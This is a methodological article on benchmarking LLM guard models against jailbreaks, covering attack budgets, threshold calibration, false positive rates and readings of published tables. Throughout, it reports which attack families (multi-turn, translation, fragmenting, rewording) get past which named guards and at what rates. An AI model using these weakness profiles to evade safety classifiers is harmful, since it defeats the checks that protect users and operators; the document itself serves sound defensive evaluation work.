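The columns should come from different attack families, because five versions of suffix search would give five columns with much the same information. Wang and colleagues chose nine attacks, covering human-written, optimised, rewriting, disguising and multi-turn methods. They ran these against 13 guard configurations, counting the input and output versions of a guard separately. Six of the nine columns are based on 100 harmful requests each, while the column of human-written jailbreaks is based on 1,000 prompts.

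They also included a row with no guard, which is essential if the cells hold attack success rates (ASRs). One column consists of harmful requests in Bengali. Llama 3 8B without a guard gave harmful help on only 4.4% of them, so every guard was bound to have a low ASR there. The original Llama Guard, used as an input filter, let through 95.2% of these prompts, and the ASR was still 4.4%.

A column of undisguised requests is useful for a similar reason. If a guard misses the undisguised version of a request, a miss on the disguised version isn't evidence that the disguise worked.

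### Replayed and regenerated prompts

A researcher replays an attack by running it once, usually against the target model without a guard, and giving the same saved prompts to every guard. The researcher regenerates an attack by running all of it again for each guard, with that guard in place, so that the search can adjust when the guard blocks an attempt.

Replay takes less compute and compares guards more cleanly. Every guard gets identical inputs, so any difference within a column comes from the guards. Replay can show that one guard stops more of a fixed set of prompts than another, but not how either would do against an attacker who notices the block and tries something else. A replayed bypass rate is therefore only a lower bound on the worst case.

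Regenerating the attack prompts for each guard measures the share of requests on which the attack, with a given budget, gets past that guard. But the guards then receive different prompts, so a difference between two rows is partly due to luck in the search.

Wang and colleagues' results happen to contain a check on how large this luck can be. Their perplexity filter let through every prompt in eight of the nine columns, so in those columns its ASRs should match the row with no guard. In the five columns with replayed prompts, they match to the last digit. In the three with regenerated prompts, they don't:

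| Attack | ASR, no guard | ASR, filter that blocked nothing |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 13% | 14% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 49% | 48% |
| X-Teaming | 91% | 96% |

The filter can't have made X-Teaming more successful, so the 5-point increase must come from variation between runs of the attack. A 5-point gap between two real guards in that column is therefore weak evidence that one is better than the other.

Many tables mix the two methods without marking it in the headings, though Wang and colleagues explain in their text which attacks use which method. Their human-written prompts, their Bengali prompts and those of ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack, are the same for every guard and target model. They tuned the GCG, AutoDAN and DrAttack prompts to each target model, then gave the same prompts to all the guards protecting that model. TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming produced new prompts for each guard.

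The way an attack's prompts are produced makes some columns harder than others, regardless of the attack's basic idea. ActorAttack and X-Teaming both use several turns, and their attack success rates against the unguarded Llama 3 were 22.7% and 91%, respectively. X-Teaming may have the better strategy, but it could also revise its messages in response to this model, while the ActorAttack prompts came from a public dataset.

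Even a single attack can be applied unevenly across models. Chao and colleagues tuned GCG suffixes separately on Vicuna and Llama 2, where the ASRs were 80% and 3%. OpenAI doesn't release its models' weights, so for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they reused the Vicuna suffixes and got 47% and 4%. The similar ASRs for Llama 2 and GPT-4 therefore aren't comparable, because the first comes from an attack with full access to its target and the second from prompts made for a different model. Chouldechova and colleagues call these direct and transfer attacks and treat them as different conditions. A table should state for each column which model the attack was tuned on and whether the guard was in place during the search.

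### Matching the budgets

Within a column, an attack needs the same budget against every guard. Otherwise, the differences between rows will partly reflect differences in budget. *DARWIN* (2026), which develops an attacker and a guard together, follows this rule and regenerates the attacks for every cell of its table. It saves the attacker and the guard at seven stages and runs every saved attacker against every saved guard, which gives 49 cells. In each cell, an attack can query the target at most 60 times.

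Matching budgets across columns is harder because attacks are limited in different ways. In Wang and colleagues' table, GCG had 500 optimisation steps, LLM-Fuzzer had up to 200 queries, and TAP searched a tree of prompts up to five levels deep. These limits can't be converted into a common unit, so the table ranks guards more reliably than it ranks attacks. Nguyen and colleagues add that attacks given the same number of replies still use different amounts of computation, since some also compute gradients or call other models. They recommend reporting the number of parallel searches, the stopping rule, the extra model calls and, where possible, results at several budgets.

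An attack's strength also depends on the model that writes its prompts. Wang and colleagues used Vicuna 13B for TAP, GPT-3.5 for LLM-Fuzzer, GPT-4o for DrAttack and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for X-Teaming, so X-Teaming may have had an advantage over TAP because of the model alone. Shen and colleagues avoid this by using one model across attacks and for the defences that need a helper model, but an attack designed for a stronger model might then look weaker than it is.

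If the cells hold ASRs from many tries, the plain requests should get as many tries as the attack, because resampling alone can raise an ASR a good deal. Llama 2 gave harmful help on none of Nguyen and colleagues' 50 plain requests when each was tried once. After 100 tries each at an ordinary randomness setting, the figure was 50% according to their StrongREJECT-style judge and 42% according to a rough manual check.

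### Setting each guard's threshold

Any guard with an adjustable threshold can have a low bypass rate if the threshold is low enough, so a fair table sets the thresholds to give every guard the same false positive rate (FPR). The researcher picks a target FPR, α, and scores a calibration set of harmless prompts. The threshold is then

t = the (1 − α) quantile of the guard's scores on the calibration set.

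With 200 calibration prompts and α = 5%, the threshold falls just below the ten highest scores. With α = 1%, it depends on only two prompts, so a strict target requires a larger calibration set. Some guards output only yes or no, which leaves the researcher no threshold to adjust. For these guards, the researcher should report the FPR beside the bypass rates.

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against FPR at every threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC is the average recall over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, but most of that range is useless in practice because nobody would run a guard that flags 40% of harmless prompts.

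Suppose every attack prompt scores higher than 94% of harmless prompts but lower than the other 6%. The AUROC is high, at 0.94, but at an FPR of 5% the guard catches no attacks because the threshold lies within the scores of that top 6%. Recall jumps from zero to 100% once the FPR passes 6%.

MTK's results against SAA on Llama 2 are close to this invented case. The AUROC was 0.942. Recall was 11.4% at a measured FPR of 5.4%, and 100% at an FPR of 7.6%.

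Tehabsim and colleagues found many such gaps. They tested four detectors that use the target model's activations or gradients on four chat models, giving 16 combinations. At a target FPR of 5%, 11 of the 16 had at least one sizeable attack family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a recall below 20%. At a target of 1%, no combination had an average recall above 41.6% over the twelve families. MTK on Llama 3 had the highest average AUROC, 0.962, but an average recall of 17.4%.

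Tehabsim and colleagues warn against using these results to rank detectors, because they tested small open chat models from 2023 and 2024 and had to adapt two of the detectors to some of them. The figures also don't carry over to guards that read only text, such as Llama Guard 3. But the mathematics applies to any guard that produces a score, so recall at a stated FPR is the more useful number for a guard table.

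### When a threshold meets different harmless prompts

A threshold that gives a 5% FPR on one harmless dataset can give a very different rate on another. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% FPR using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and MTK's FPR on other Dolly prompts was close to 5%. On harmless ToxicChat prompts from real users, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the target model. They also tested the four detectors and a perplexity filter on WildChat, another collection of real conversations, and the FPR was above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

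Some of this could be chance, because 200 prompts are only enough to set a threshold roughly. By their estimate, chance could explain rates up to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. An equally small sample from ToxicChat produced a lower FPR than the Dolly sample did, so the size of the calibration set doesn't explain the results either.

This happens because Dolly prompts get lower scores than real users' prompts, which pulls the threshold down. MTK and a simple linear probe also used Dolly prompts as part of their reference data for harmless prompts, so their thresholds were calibrated on prompts similar to those they had already been given as examples.

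Calibrating on ToxicChat brings the FPR back to about 5%, but at a cost in recall. These are the linear probe's results, with recall averaged over the twelve attack families:

| Target model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Recall, Dolly threshold | Recall, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
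| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

A paper that used only Dolly could report a recall of 95.4% at an FPR of 5% for Llama 2. An operator with users like ToxicChat's could get that recall only with an FPR of 19.8%. Lowering the FPR to 4.0% would reduce recall to 70.5%. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though still imperfectly, so real traffic from elsewhere is a better substitute for an operator's own traffic than a curated set is.

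### Why the table needs harmless columns

A guard that blocks everything has a bypass rate of 0% against every attack, so it would rank first in a table with only attack columns. Testing it on harmless queries is necessary to show that its false positive rate (FPR) is 100%.

The harmless counterparts in JailbreakBench serve this purpose. For instance, one harmful request is about setting up a fake charity, and its counterpart is about businesses that have misused donations. A guard that reacts to keywords tends to flag both. Chao and colleagues mark any defence that leads to refusals on more than 90% of the harmless requests, a threshold that catches only the most extreme cases.

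In the row with no guard, Llama 2 refused more than 60% of these harmless requests and Vicuna refused 9%. Someone who counted refusals by the whole system might therefore blame a guard for refusals that came from Llama 2. Counting only the guard's own flags avoids this problem.

Even a low FPR can be a serious problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a service gets one million queries, of which 0.1% are malicious, and its guard has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 2%. There are 1,000 malicious queries, and the guard flags 900 of them. It also flags 2% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 19,980. In general, if π is the share of queries that are malicious,

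share of alarms that are real = π × recall ÷ (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR).

In this example, 900 of the 20,880 alarms are real, or about 4.3%. Perfect recall would add only 100 real alarms, while halving the false positive rate (FPR) would remove 9,990 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.09%. At an FPR of 27.2%, which MTK had on Mistral with the Dolly threshold, there would be more than 270,000 false alarms.

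How much these false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. A team of reviewers could not read 20,000 false alarms to find 900 attacks. If the guard instead refuses every query it flags, 2% of ordinary queries go unanswered, which some operators might accept.

For this calculation, the harmless prompts should resemble ordinary traffic. A second, harder set shows which kinds of harmless prompts a guard wrongly flags. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts that look toxic but are harmless, and Wang and colleagues tested guards on 1,000 of them and on 805 everyday instructions from AlpacaEval. The highest FPR of any guard was 22.1% on OR-Bench and 8.3% on AlpacaEval. Since hard prompts are rare in most services, using 22.1% in the formula above would greatly overstate the number of false alarms.

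XSTest is a smaller set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Chao and colleagues used 100 examples from it when testing judges, and found that HarmBench's classifier wrongly labelled many of them harmful. According to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), sets of hard but unambiguous prompts like XSTest are too small, while larger sets either have too few hard prompts or include machine-written ones that could also serve a harmful purpose. Some apparent false positives on a large set may therefore be reasonable flags, so a sample of them is worth reading. A guard's results on hard sets also depend on whether its training data included similar harmless prompts.

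### Judging and reporting uncertainty

The judge's accuracy needs checking separately for each column, because its error rate can differ between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that unreadable suffixes may make target models give confused replies, which some judges wrongly count as successes. A column of suffix attacks could then have an inflated ASR even if the judge is accurate on the others. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that a HarmBench evaluation had counted as harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm. They therefore interpret recall as the share of attack prompts detected and make no claim about how much harm the detectors prevent.

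Each cell is an estimate from a limited number of requests. For a count of passes out of n independent prompts, the Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. The 95% intervals are:

| Observed bypass rate | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% to 3.6% | 0% to 0.4% |
| 10% | 4.9% to 17.6% | 8.2% to 12.0% |
| 50% | 39.8% to 60.2% | 46.9% to 53.1% |

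*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* describes safety datasets as usually containing 100 to 500 harmful prompts, too few for reliable comparisons between systems. With 100 prompts, a guard that lets none through could still have a true bypass rate of 3%. Using ten times as many prompts makes the confidence interval on the bypass rate about three times narrower, or about ten times narrower when the rate is near zero.

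Replayed prompts partly make up for small samples, because the researcher can compare two guards prompt by prompt. Suppose guard A lets through 10 of 100 attack prompts and guard B lets through 20. Their separate intervals, 4.9% to 17.6% and 12.7% to 29.2%, overlap. But if B let through the same 10 prompts as A plus 10 more, the guards disagreed on 10 prompts and A was right on all of them. If the guards were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would happen only about 0.2% of the time. If they let through entirely different prompts, A was right on 20 disagreements and B on 10, and a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance about 10% of the time. The bypass rates are the same in both cases, so a paper should publish each guard's verdict on every prompt as well as the totals.

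Large tables also contain some errors by chance. Wang and colleagues' table has 117 cells, from 13 guard rows and nine attacks, so even with correct 95% intervals, about six could miss the true value. The most surprising cell in a table is a good candidate for a rerun.

These intervals reflect only the sampling of attack prompts and treat the threshold as fixed, although it also comes from a sample. For MTK against SAA on Llama 2, the 500 prompts give an interval of roughly 9% to 15% around the recall of 11.4%, but a small shift in the threshold raises recall to 100%. Resampling the calibration prompts as well as the attack prompts, and recalculating the threshold each time, would show this sensitivity.

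Results for detectors that compare a prompt with stored examples also depend on which examples are stored. MTK uses 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half harmful. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew this reference set and kept the test prompts fixed, recall against SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The 100% in the table above came from the random seed in MTK's released configuration, while the median over 50 seeds was 30.3%. The released seed ranked first of 50 runs by average AUROC on three of the models and second on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose the seeds. One run of such a detector is not enough to fill a cell in the table.

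They also changed the reference set deliberately, replacing 200 of the 800 harmful prompts with ones in the style of SAA and resetting the threshold. On Llama 3, recall against SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average over the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change made nearly every result worse. Recall against SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average over the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A row for a detector like this should therefore identify the reference set as well as the threshold, and give the spread of results over several draws.

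## Reading published tables by row, by column and by crossing

A row shows which attacks a guard is weak against, and a column shows whether an attack is hard for every guard or only for some. Comparing two rows across two columns shows whether the better guard depends on the attack. If guard A beats guard B in one column and loses to it in the other, the table contains a ranking reversal. If a table had no reversals, every operator could use the same ranking.

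### Seven guards on nine collections of prompts

*DARWIN* trains a guard against an evolving attacker and compares it with six existing guards on nine sets of harmful prompts. The cells give recall in percent, so higher is better.

| Guard | HarmBench | JBB-Behaviors | StrongREJECT | Aegis 2.0 | OpenAI Moderation | WildGuardTest | S-Eval | Semantic Router | JailbreakHub | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
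| ShieldGemma | 45.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 70.0 | 92.1 | 41.2 | 27.2 | 46.8 | 33.2 | 54.0 |
| Nemotron Guard | 68.5 | 92.0 | 99.4 | 87.3 | 96.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 81.8 |
| Granite Guardian | 74.5 | 97.0 | 99.4 | 84.5 | 89.5 | 73.8 | 56.0 | 74.8 | 77.2 | 80.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.2 | 98.0 | 97.4 | 66.2 | 78.5 | 66.6 | 42.8 | 48.0 | 31.2 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 98.2 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 84.2 | 91.6 | 84.8 | 52.0 | 74.8 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
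| YuFeng-XGuard | 75.5 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 87.6 | 97.7 | 87.6 | 92.0 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 89.0 |
| DARWIN-Guard | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 91.9 | 99.4 | 91.8 | 90.0 | 87.6 | 95.2 | 95.0 |

These columns are collections of prompts, not attacks that someone ran for the table. HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JBB-Behaviors (the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench) are mainly lists of plain requests. Llama Guard 3's 97.2% on HarmBench therefore measures how well it recognises those requests when they are undisguised, not how well it detects the 18 attacks in the HarmBench study. JailbreakHub instead consists of jailbreaks that people shared online.

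In its row, Llama Guard 3 has recall above 97% on the three lists of plain requests and below 50% on S-Eval, Semantic Router (a jailbreak detection dataset) and JailbreakHub. Its average of 69.5% is close to its recall on only two of the nine columns. Judged by this row, it is an excellent guard for an operator who expects blunt requests, but it misses about two in three jailbreaks copied from the internet.

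In the StrongREJECT column, six of the seven guards score above 97%, so the column barely separates them. S-Eval has the lowest average over the six existing guards, at about 55%, but YuFeng-XGuard scores 92.0% there while no other existing guard exceeds 60.4%. The column is therefore hard for most guards but not inherently hard. YuFeng-XGuard's score also calls for caution because the S-Eval and YuFeng-XGuard papers have five authors in common. The guard may use the same definition of harm as the benchmark, or its training data may resemble the test prompts.

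Every score in the S-Eval, Semantic Router and JailbreakHub columns is a multiple of 0.4, which suggests that each column is based on 250 prompts. If so, Llama Guard 3's 31.2% on JailbreakHub has a 95% interval of roughly 6 points either way, and Qwen3Guard (80.4%) and YuFeng-XGuard (80.8%) differ by one prompt in that column.

The bottom row needs the most caution because it shows results for the developers' own guard. DARWIN-Guard has the highest recall in seven columns, ties for the highest in one and comes second in one. It started as a copy of Qwen3Guard and had 20 more rounds of training, so its lead of about 10 points over Qwen3Guard is an estimate of what that training added. The other guards got no comparable training, and no outside team has repeated the comparison.

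The guards also ran with their ordinary yes-or-no decisions, without thresholds matched on harmless prompts. In the JBB-Behaviors column, YuFeng-XGuard has 99.0% and DARWIN-Guard 100.0%, but this near-perfect recall is much less impressive given that YuFeng-XGuard flagged 41% of the harmless counterparts of the same requests and DARWIN-Guard flagged 20%. *DARWIN* also reports that its guard allows nearly 100% of prompts from six harmless benchmarks, but these are sets like GSM8K (school mathematics) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), which few guards would mistake for harm. Part of DARWIN-Guard's advantage on the harder harmless sets may come from its training on OR-Bench.

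### Computing a reversal

Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian change places between two of the columns:

| Guard | HarmBench | JailbreakHub |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.2% | 31.2% |
| Granite Guardian | 74.5% | 77.2% |
| Difference | +22.7 | −46.0 |

The opposite signs in the bottom row are the reversal. Both gaps are far too large to be chance in samples of several hundred prompts. If a share w of harmful prompts resembles HarmBench's and the rest resemble JailbreakHub's, Llama Guard 3 catches more when

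22.7w > 46.0(1 − w),

which means when w is above about 67%. The two guards' averages over all nine columns, 69.5% and 80.7%, would lead a reader to pick Granite Guardian whatever the mixture.

Llama Guard 3's lead on HarmBench doesn't show that it is the better guard for plain requests, because the two guards are one point apart on JBB-Behaviors and Granite Guardian is ahead on StrongREJECT. Something particular to HarmBench's requests separates the guards. Nemotron Guard and YuFeng-XGuard also score at least 92% on the other two lists but no more than 75.5% on HarmBench.

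The HarmBench column accounts for most of the large reversals in the table. The six existing guards make 15 pairs, and in 10 of them each guard scores higher than the other in at least one column. Many of these reversals are tiny, such as ShieldGemma's half-point lead over Qwen3Guard on OpenAI Moderation. If each guard must lead by at least 10 points in some column, five pairs remain. Without HarmBench, only one of those five remains, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3. So a reader who finds a reversal should check whether the order holds in a third column of the same kind.

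A reversal is more useful when the requests stay fixed and only the disguise changes. *DARWIN* also ran automated attacks on Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard using HarmBench's requests. An attack had up to 60 tries per request, and a success counted only if a judge found that the prompt kept its harmful intent. The plain column below is one minus the recall from the large table, and the other columns are attack success rates against the guard alone.

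| Guard | Plain | TAP | ReNeLLM | AutoDAN-Turbo | MAJIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 1.8% | 58.7% | 64.5% | 79.2% | 84.2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 24.5% | 44.2% | 51.7% | 64.7% | 82.7% |

TAP and ReNeLLM reword the request, AutoDAN-Turbo finds and reuses rewording strategies, and MAJIC combines several strategies. Qwen3Guard misses far fewer of the plain requests, but YuFeng-XGuard does better against all four attacks. The order is the same when the attacks start from AdvBench's requests instead. The plain column had one try and the others up to 60, so the rise from left to right is partly due to the extra tries. The two guards can still be compared within each column, because both faced the same number of tries. The gap between them shrinks to 1.5 points against MAJIC. When an attack gets past nearly everything, its column shows that the attack is strong but can't show which guard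 is better.

### Nine attacks on thirteen guard set-ups

Wang and colleagues used attacks as their columns. These are the bypass rates, in percent, of six guards in front of Llama 3 8B:

| Guard | Human-written | GCG | AutoDAN | TAP | LLM-Fuzzer | DrAttack | Bengali | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (original) | 56 | 39 | 48 | 46 | 68 | 84 | 95 | 97 | 100 |
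| Prompt Guard | 0 | 8 | 42 | 94 | 0 | 94 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |
| WildGuard | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 50 | 80 | 76 | 98 |
| GuardReasoner | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 36 | 35 | 74 | 96 |
| SelfDefend (Intent) | 29 | 7 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 13 | 58 | 77 | 97 |
| Gradient Cuff | 6 | 14 | 2 | 9 | 48 | 13 | 15 | 65 | 71 |

The first five guards read only the prompt. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and SelfDefend (Intent) uses a language model to summarise what the user wants before judging it. Gradient Cuff measures how small changes in the prompt affect the target model's tendency to refuse, so it needs access to the target model's internals.

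WildGuard lets through at most 6% of the prompts in the first five columns and at least half of those in the last four, so its average, 35%, isn't close to any of its nine cells. GuardReasoner's row shows the same pattern with lower numbers. Both guards handle human-written, optimised and reworded jailbreaks well but do badly when an attack splits the request into fragments (DrAttack), translates it or spreads it over several turns.

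Every guard does badly in the X-Teaming column. On Llama 3, at least 71% of X-Teaming conversations pass each of the 13 set-ups, and on Vicuna 13B the ASR is at least 90% with every guard. X-Teaming uses many turns and also adapts to the guard, so its column combines two difficulties. ActorAttack's prompts are fixed, but they still pass every guard in the table at least about 65% of the time, which suggests that the many-turn format is a problem even without adaptation.

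Which of Prompt Guard and the original Llama Guard does better depends on the attack. Prompt Guard stops every human-written jailbreak, while Llama Guard lets through 56%. Against TAP, however, Prompt Guard lets through 94% and Llama Guard 46%. Two versions of SelfDefend, which prompt the checking model differently, show a less expected reversal. The Direct version, which looks for harmful passages in the text, lets through 59% of DrAttack prompts, compared with 13% for the Intent version. On human-written jailbreaks, the Direct version does slightly better, letting through 27% compared with 29%. Changing a guard's instructions can thus change a cell as much as replacing the guard.

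Gradient Cuff has the lowest average bypass rate in the table, 27%, but its rate rises to 57% when the target model is Vicuna. The rate for GradSafe, which also uses the target model's gradients, rises from 64% to 99.5%. WildGuard's average is the same on both models. Detectors that use gradients rely on the target model's safety training, and Wang and colleagues attribute the increases to Vicuna's weaker training. These two detectors' rows therefore describe each detector combined with a particular target model, and a reader can't assume the results hold for a different one.

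Gradient Cuff also let through none of the Bengali prompts on Vicuna. It may be excellent at detecting these attacks, or it may flag Bengali text in general. The study's false positive rates don't show which, because its harmless prompts come from AlpacaEval and OR-Bench, which are in English. Interpreting a column of attacks in another language requires results on harmless prompts in that language.

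### Rows that use different yardsticks

Wang and colleagues also tested some guards on the target model's replies. On Llama 3, the output version of GuardReasoner has the lowest average bypass rate, 14.1%, while the input version has 28.0%. These rates aren't comparable, because an output guard can only miss an attack if the reply is harmful, and Llama 3 with no guard gave harmful replies to only 23.7% of attacks, averaged over the columns. An output guard that never flagged anything would therefore score 23.7% and rank above every input guard. The output version of Llama Guard scores 22.5%, so it caught almost none of the harmful replies.

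The ASR puts input and output guards on the same scale:

| Guard | Average ASR, Llama 3 | Average ASR, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 23.7% | 64.9% |
| GuardReasoner, input | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| GuardReasoner, output | 14.1% | 19.2% |
| WildGuard, input | 14.3% | 18.5% |
| SelfDefend (Intent) | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| WildGuard, output | 15.8% | 22.5% |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 34.3% |
| Gradient Cuff | 14.8% | 41.1% |
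| Llama Guard, input | 22.7% | 50.6% |

On Llama 3, GuardReasoner and Prompt Guard are less than 3 points apart, because the model itself refuses most of what Prompt Guard lets through. On Vicuna, which refuses less, the gap is almost 19 points.

One cell in the ASR table looks wrong. SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in several copies of the prompt and compares the replies, has an ASR of 89.3% against ActorAttack on Llama 3, compared with 22.7% without any guard. A fourfold increase suggests some difference in how the conversations were run or scored, although altering characters might occasionally draw out a harmful reply. The jump is nearly the same on Vicuna. Wang and colleagues rank SmoothLLM as the least effective defence on Llama 3, with an average ASR of 30.3%, worse than no guard. Without the ActorAttack column, the averages are 22.9% for SmoothLLM and 23.8% for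 no guard, so the claim that SmoothLLM makes the system less safe depends on this cell.

The guards with low bypass rates tend to flag more harmless prompts. SelfDefend (Direct) flagged 22.1% of the OR-Bench prompts. WildGuard's input version flagged more than 10% of them, and its output version less than 5%. Wang and colleagues give the other guards' rates mainly as scores rescaled between the best and worst guard. If the best guard's rate is near zero, the rates work out to about 10% for GuardReasoner's input version, 5% for Llama Guard's and 2% for Prompt Guard. For all three guards tested in both positions, the output version flagged fewer harmless prompts than the input version, probably because a harmless reply shows that an alarming prompt was innocent.

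Most guards added at most half a second on harmless prompts. GuardReasoner and Gradient Cuff, which have two of the strongest results in the bypass table, were slower. An input guard can even reduce the total time on attack prompts, because the target model doesn't generate a reply when the guard blocks the prompt.

### Checking the pattern against an older table

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested eight external defences on a different set of attacks in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, the benchmark now known as JailbreakRadar. The defences included the first Prompt Guard and three generations of Llama Guard, and the targets were eight chat models, the newest being Llama 3.1. The results are too old to show how current guards would do, but they are a useful check on Wang and colleagues' table because the two overlap.

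These are average ASRs with no guard, with Prompt Guard and with Llama Guard 3:

| Guard | Developer-mode template | GPTFuzz | MasterKey | PAIR | COLD | AdvPrompter | Combination | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 41% | 55% | 52% | 61% | 45% | 34% | 22% | 28% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 1% | 0% | 53% | 39% | 29% | 22% | 27% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6% | 18% | 25% | 32% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 22% |

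Prompt Guard does best by a wide margin in the first three columns, where the attacks use or modify human-written templates. Llama Guard 3 does best in all of the other five. Of the attacks in those columns, PAIR rewords the request, COLD and AdvPrompter add text to it, Combination encodes it and adds instructions about the form of the answer, and Zulu translates it. Two further attacks, DrAttack and TAP, fit the same pattern, as Prompt Guard lowered their ASR only from 62% to 55% and from 64% to 59%, respectively.

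Llama Guard 3's bypass rates in this study were 13% for the developer-mode template, 32% for GPTFuzz, 43% for PAIR, 46% for COLD, 55% for Combination and 76% for Zulu. Its predecessors did worse on several of these attacks. GPTFuzz had a bypass rate of 71% against the original Llama Guard and 54% against Llama Guard 2, and Zulu had a rate of 99% against the original. Wang and colleagues' row for the original Llama Guard is therefore a poor guide to version 3.

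The ASRs are less reliable than the bypass rates. Plain requests with no attack succeeded 41% of the time on average, more often than the unguarded Zulu and Combination attacks. The 160 requests appear to be the ones that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed, some of which no reasonable policy would forbid. Chu and colleagues found that JailbreakRadar's judge matched human labels on 94.84% of 640 replies, but in Huang and colleagues' tests it counted most failed attacks as successes. Neither problem is likely to explain why Prompt Guard's figure is 1% on GPTFuzz but 53% on PAIR, because both columns use the same requests and judge.

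The two tables support Prompt Guard's profile quite strongly. In both, it stops nearly all human-written jailbreaks and prompts from GPTFuzz or the closely related LLM-Fuzzer, but almost none from TAP, DrAttack or translation. Some version of Llama Guard, a general harm classifier, also appears in both tables, and it does worse than Prompt Guard on templates and better on reworded requests.

Two studies report different results for Prompt Guard against AutoDAN, which evolves its prompts from human-written ones. Chu and colleagues report that Prompt Guard is effective against every attack that starts from human-written prompts, including AutoDAN. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 42% of AutoDAN prompts got past it on Llama 3 and 37% on Vicuna. Both teams used the 86-million-parameter version or its contemporaries, but they generated their AutoDAN prompts in separate runs with different settings,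 which may account for the difference.

Results for perplexity filters vary even more. Chu and colleagues' filter let through 14% of Zulu prompts, while Wang and colleagues' filter let through every Bengali prompt, 4% of the GCG prompts made for Vicuna and 62% of those made for Llama 3. A perplexity filter's results depend on its threshold and on the language model that computes the perplexity, so readers can infer little from one study's cell about another filter of the same name.

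Llama Guard 3's miss rate on human-written jailbreaks also varies between studies. It missed 68.8% of the JailbreakHub prompts in *DARWIN* but only 13% of the developer-mode prompts in Chu and colleagues' table. Chu and colleagues attached their templates to known harmful questions. JailbreakHub's prompts are more varied, and a guard without a "jailbreak" category has little to recognise in a jailbreak that mentions no specific harm. Testing the same prompts with and without a harmful question would check this explanation.

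Chu and colleagues also ran all eight defences together. This brought most of the attacks to an ASR of 5% or less but left DrAttack at 34%, TAP at 19%, and PAIR and COLD at 17% each. Those four attacks don't start from human-written templates. The table has no false positive rates, so it doesn't show how many harmless prompts the combination would block.

### What a pooled score hides

Some benchmarks pool all the prompts and report a single score per guard. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, from a 2026 ICLR workshop, tests 14 open guards on 79,331 samples from HarmBench, StrongREJECT, RealToxicityPrompts and BeaverTails. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard has the highest recall, at 83.97%. Some larger models miss up to 75% of unsafe content, including a 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard.

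A pool this large gives a precise estimate of the average, but the average may not measure jailbreak detection. HarmBench and StrongREJECT have a few hundred requests each, so together they can supply only about 1% of the samples. A guard that missed all of them would lose about a point. Nearly all of the score comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings from web pages, and BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers labelled for harm. None of the four sources is a collection of automated jailbreaks.

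The pool also mixes detection failures with differences in policy. Its eight categories include profanity, which is not among Llama Guard's fourteen. If Llama Guard labels a swear word safe, it is following its own policy, but the benchmark counts a miss. A separate column for each category would show how much of the 75% comes from such cases.

Even the order of the guards can depend on how many prompts each source contributes. Applying the recall rates from *DARWIN* to a pool of 400 HarmBench requests and 250 JailbreakHub prompts gives Granite Guardian a recall of 75.5% and Llama Guard 3 a recall of 71.8%. With only 100 JailbreakHub prompts in the pool, the same rates put Llama Guard 3 ahead, 84.0% to 75.0%.

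Weighting the datasets equally removes this dependence on size but gives a small dataset as much influence as a large one. Artificial Analysis averages F1 over three datasets. ToxicChat supplies 5,083 of the 7,232 prompts, so it would make up 70% of a pooled test. With equal weights it counts for a third, as does XSTest, which has only 450 prompts. A few changed verdicts on XSTest can therefore move the average more than the same number on ToxicChat. Artificial Analysis also reports recall and specificity (the share of harmless prompts that a guard allows), so a reader can see whether a guard's errors are misses or false alarms.

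Wang and colleagues' overall leaderboard averages five rescaled measures that are even less alike: ASR, bypass rate, delay, memory use and false positive rate. Prompt Guard comes first, helped by its speed and small size, even though about 60% of attacks pass it. GuardReasoner's input version comes last, despite having the lowest ASR of all 13 set-ups. The five measures have equal weight, so memory savings raise a guard's rank even for an operator with spare computing power, who has no use for them.

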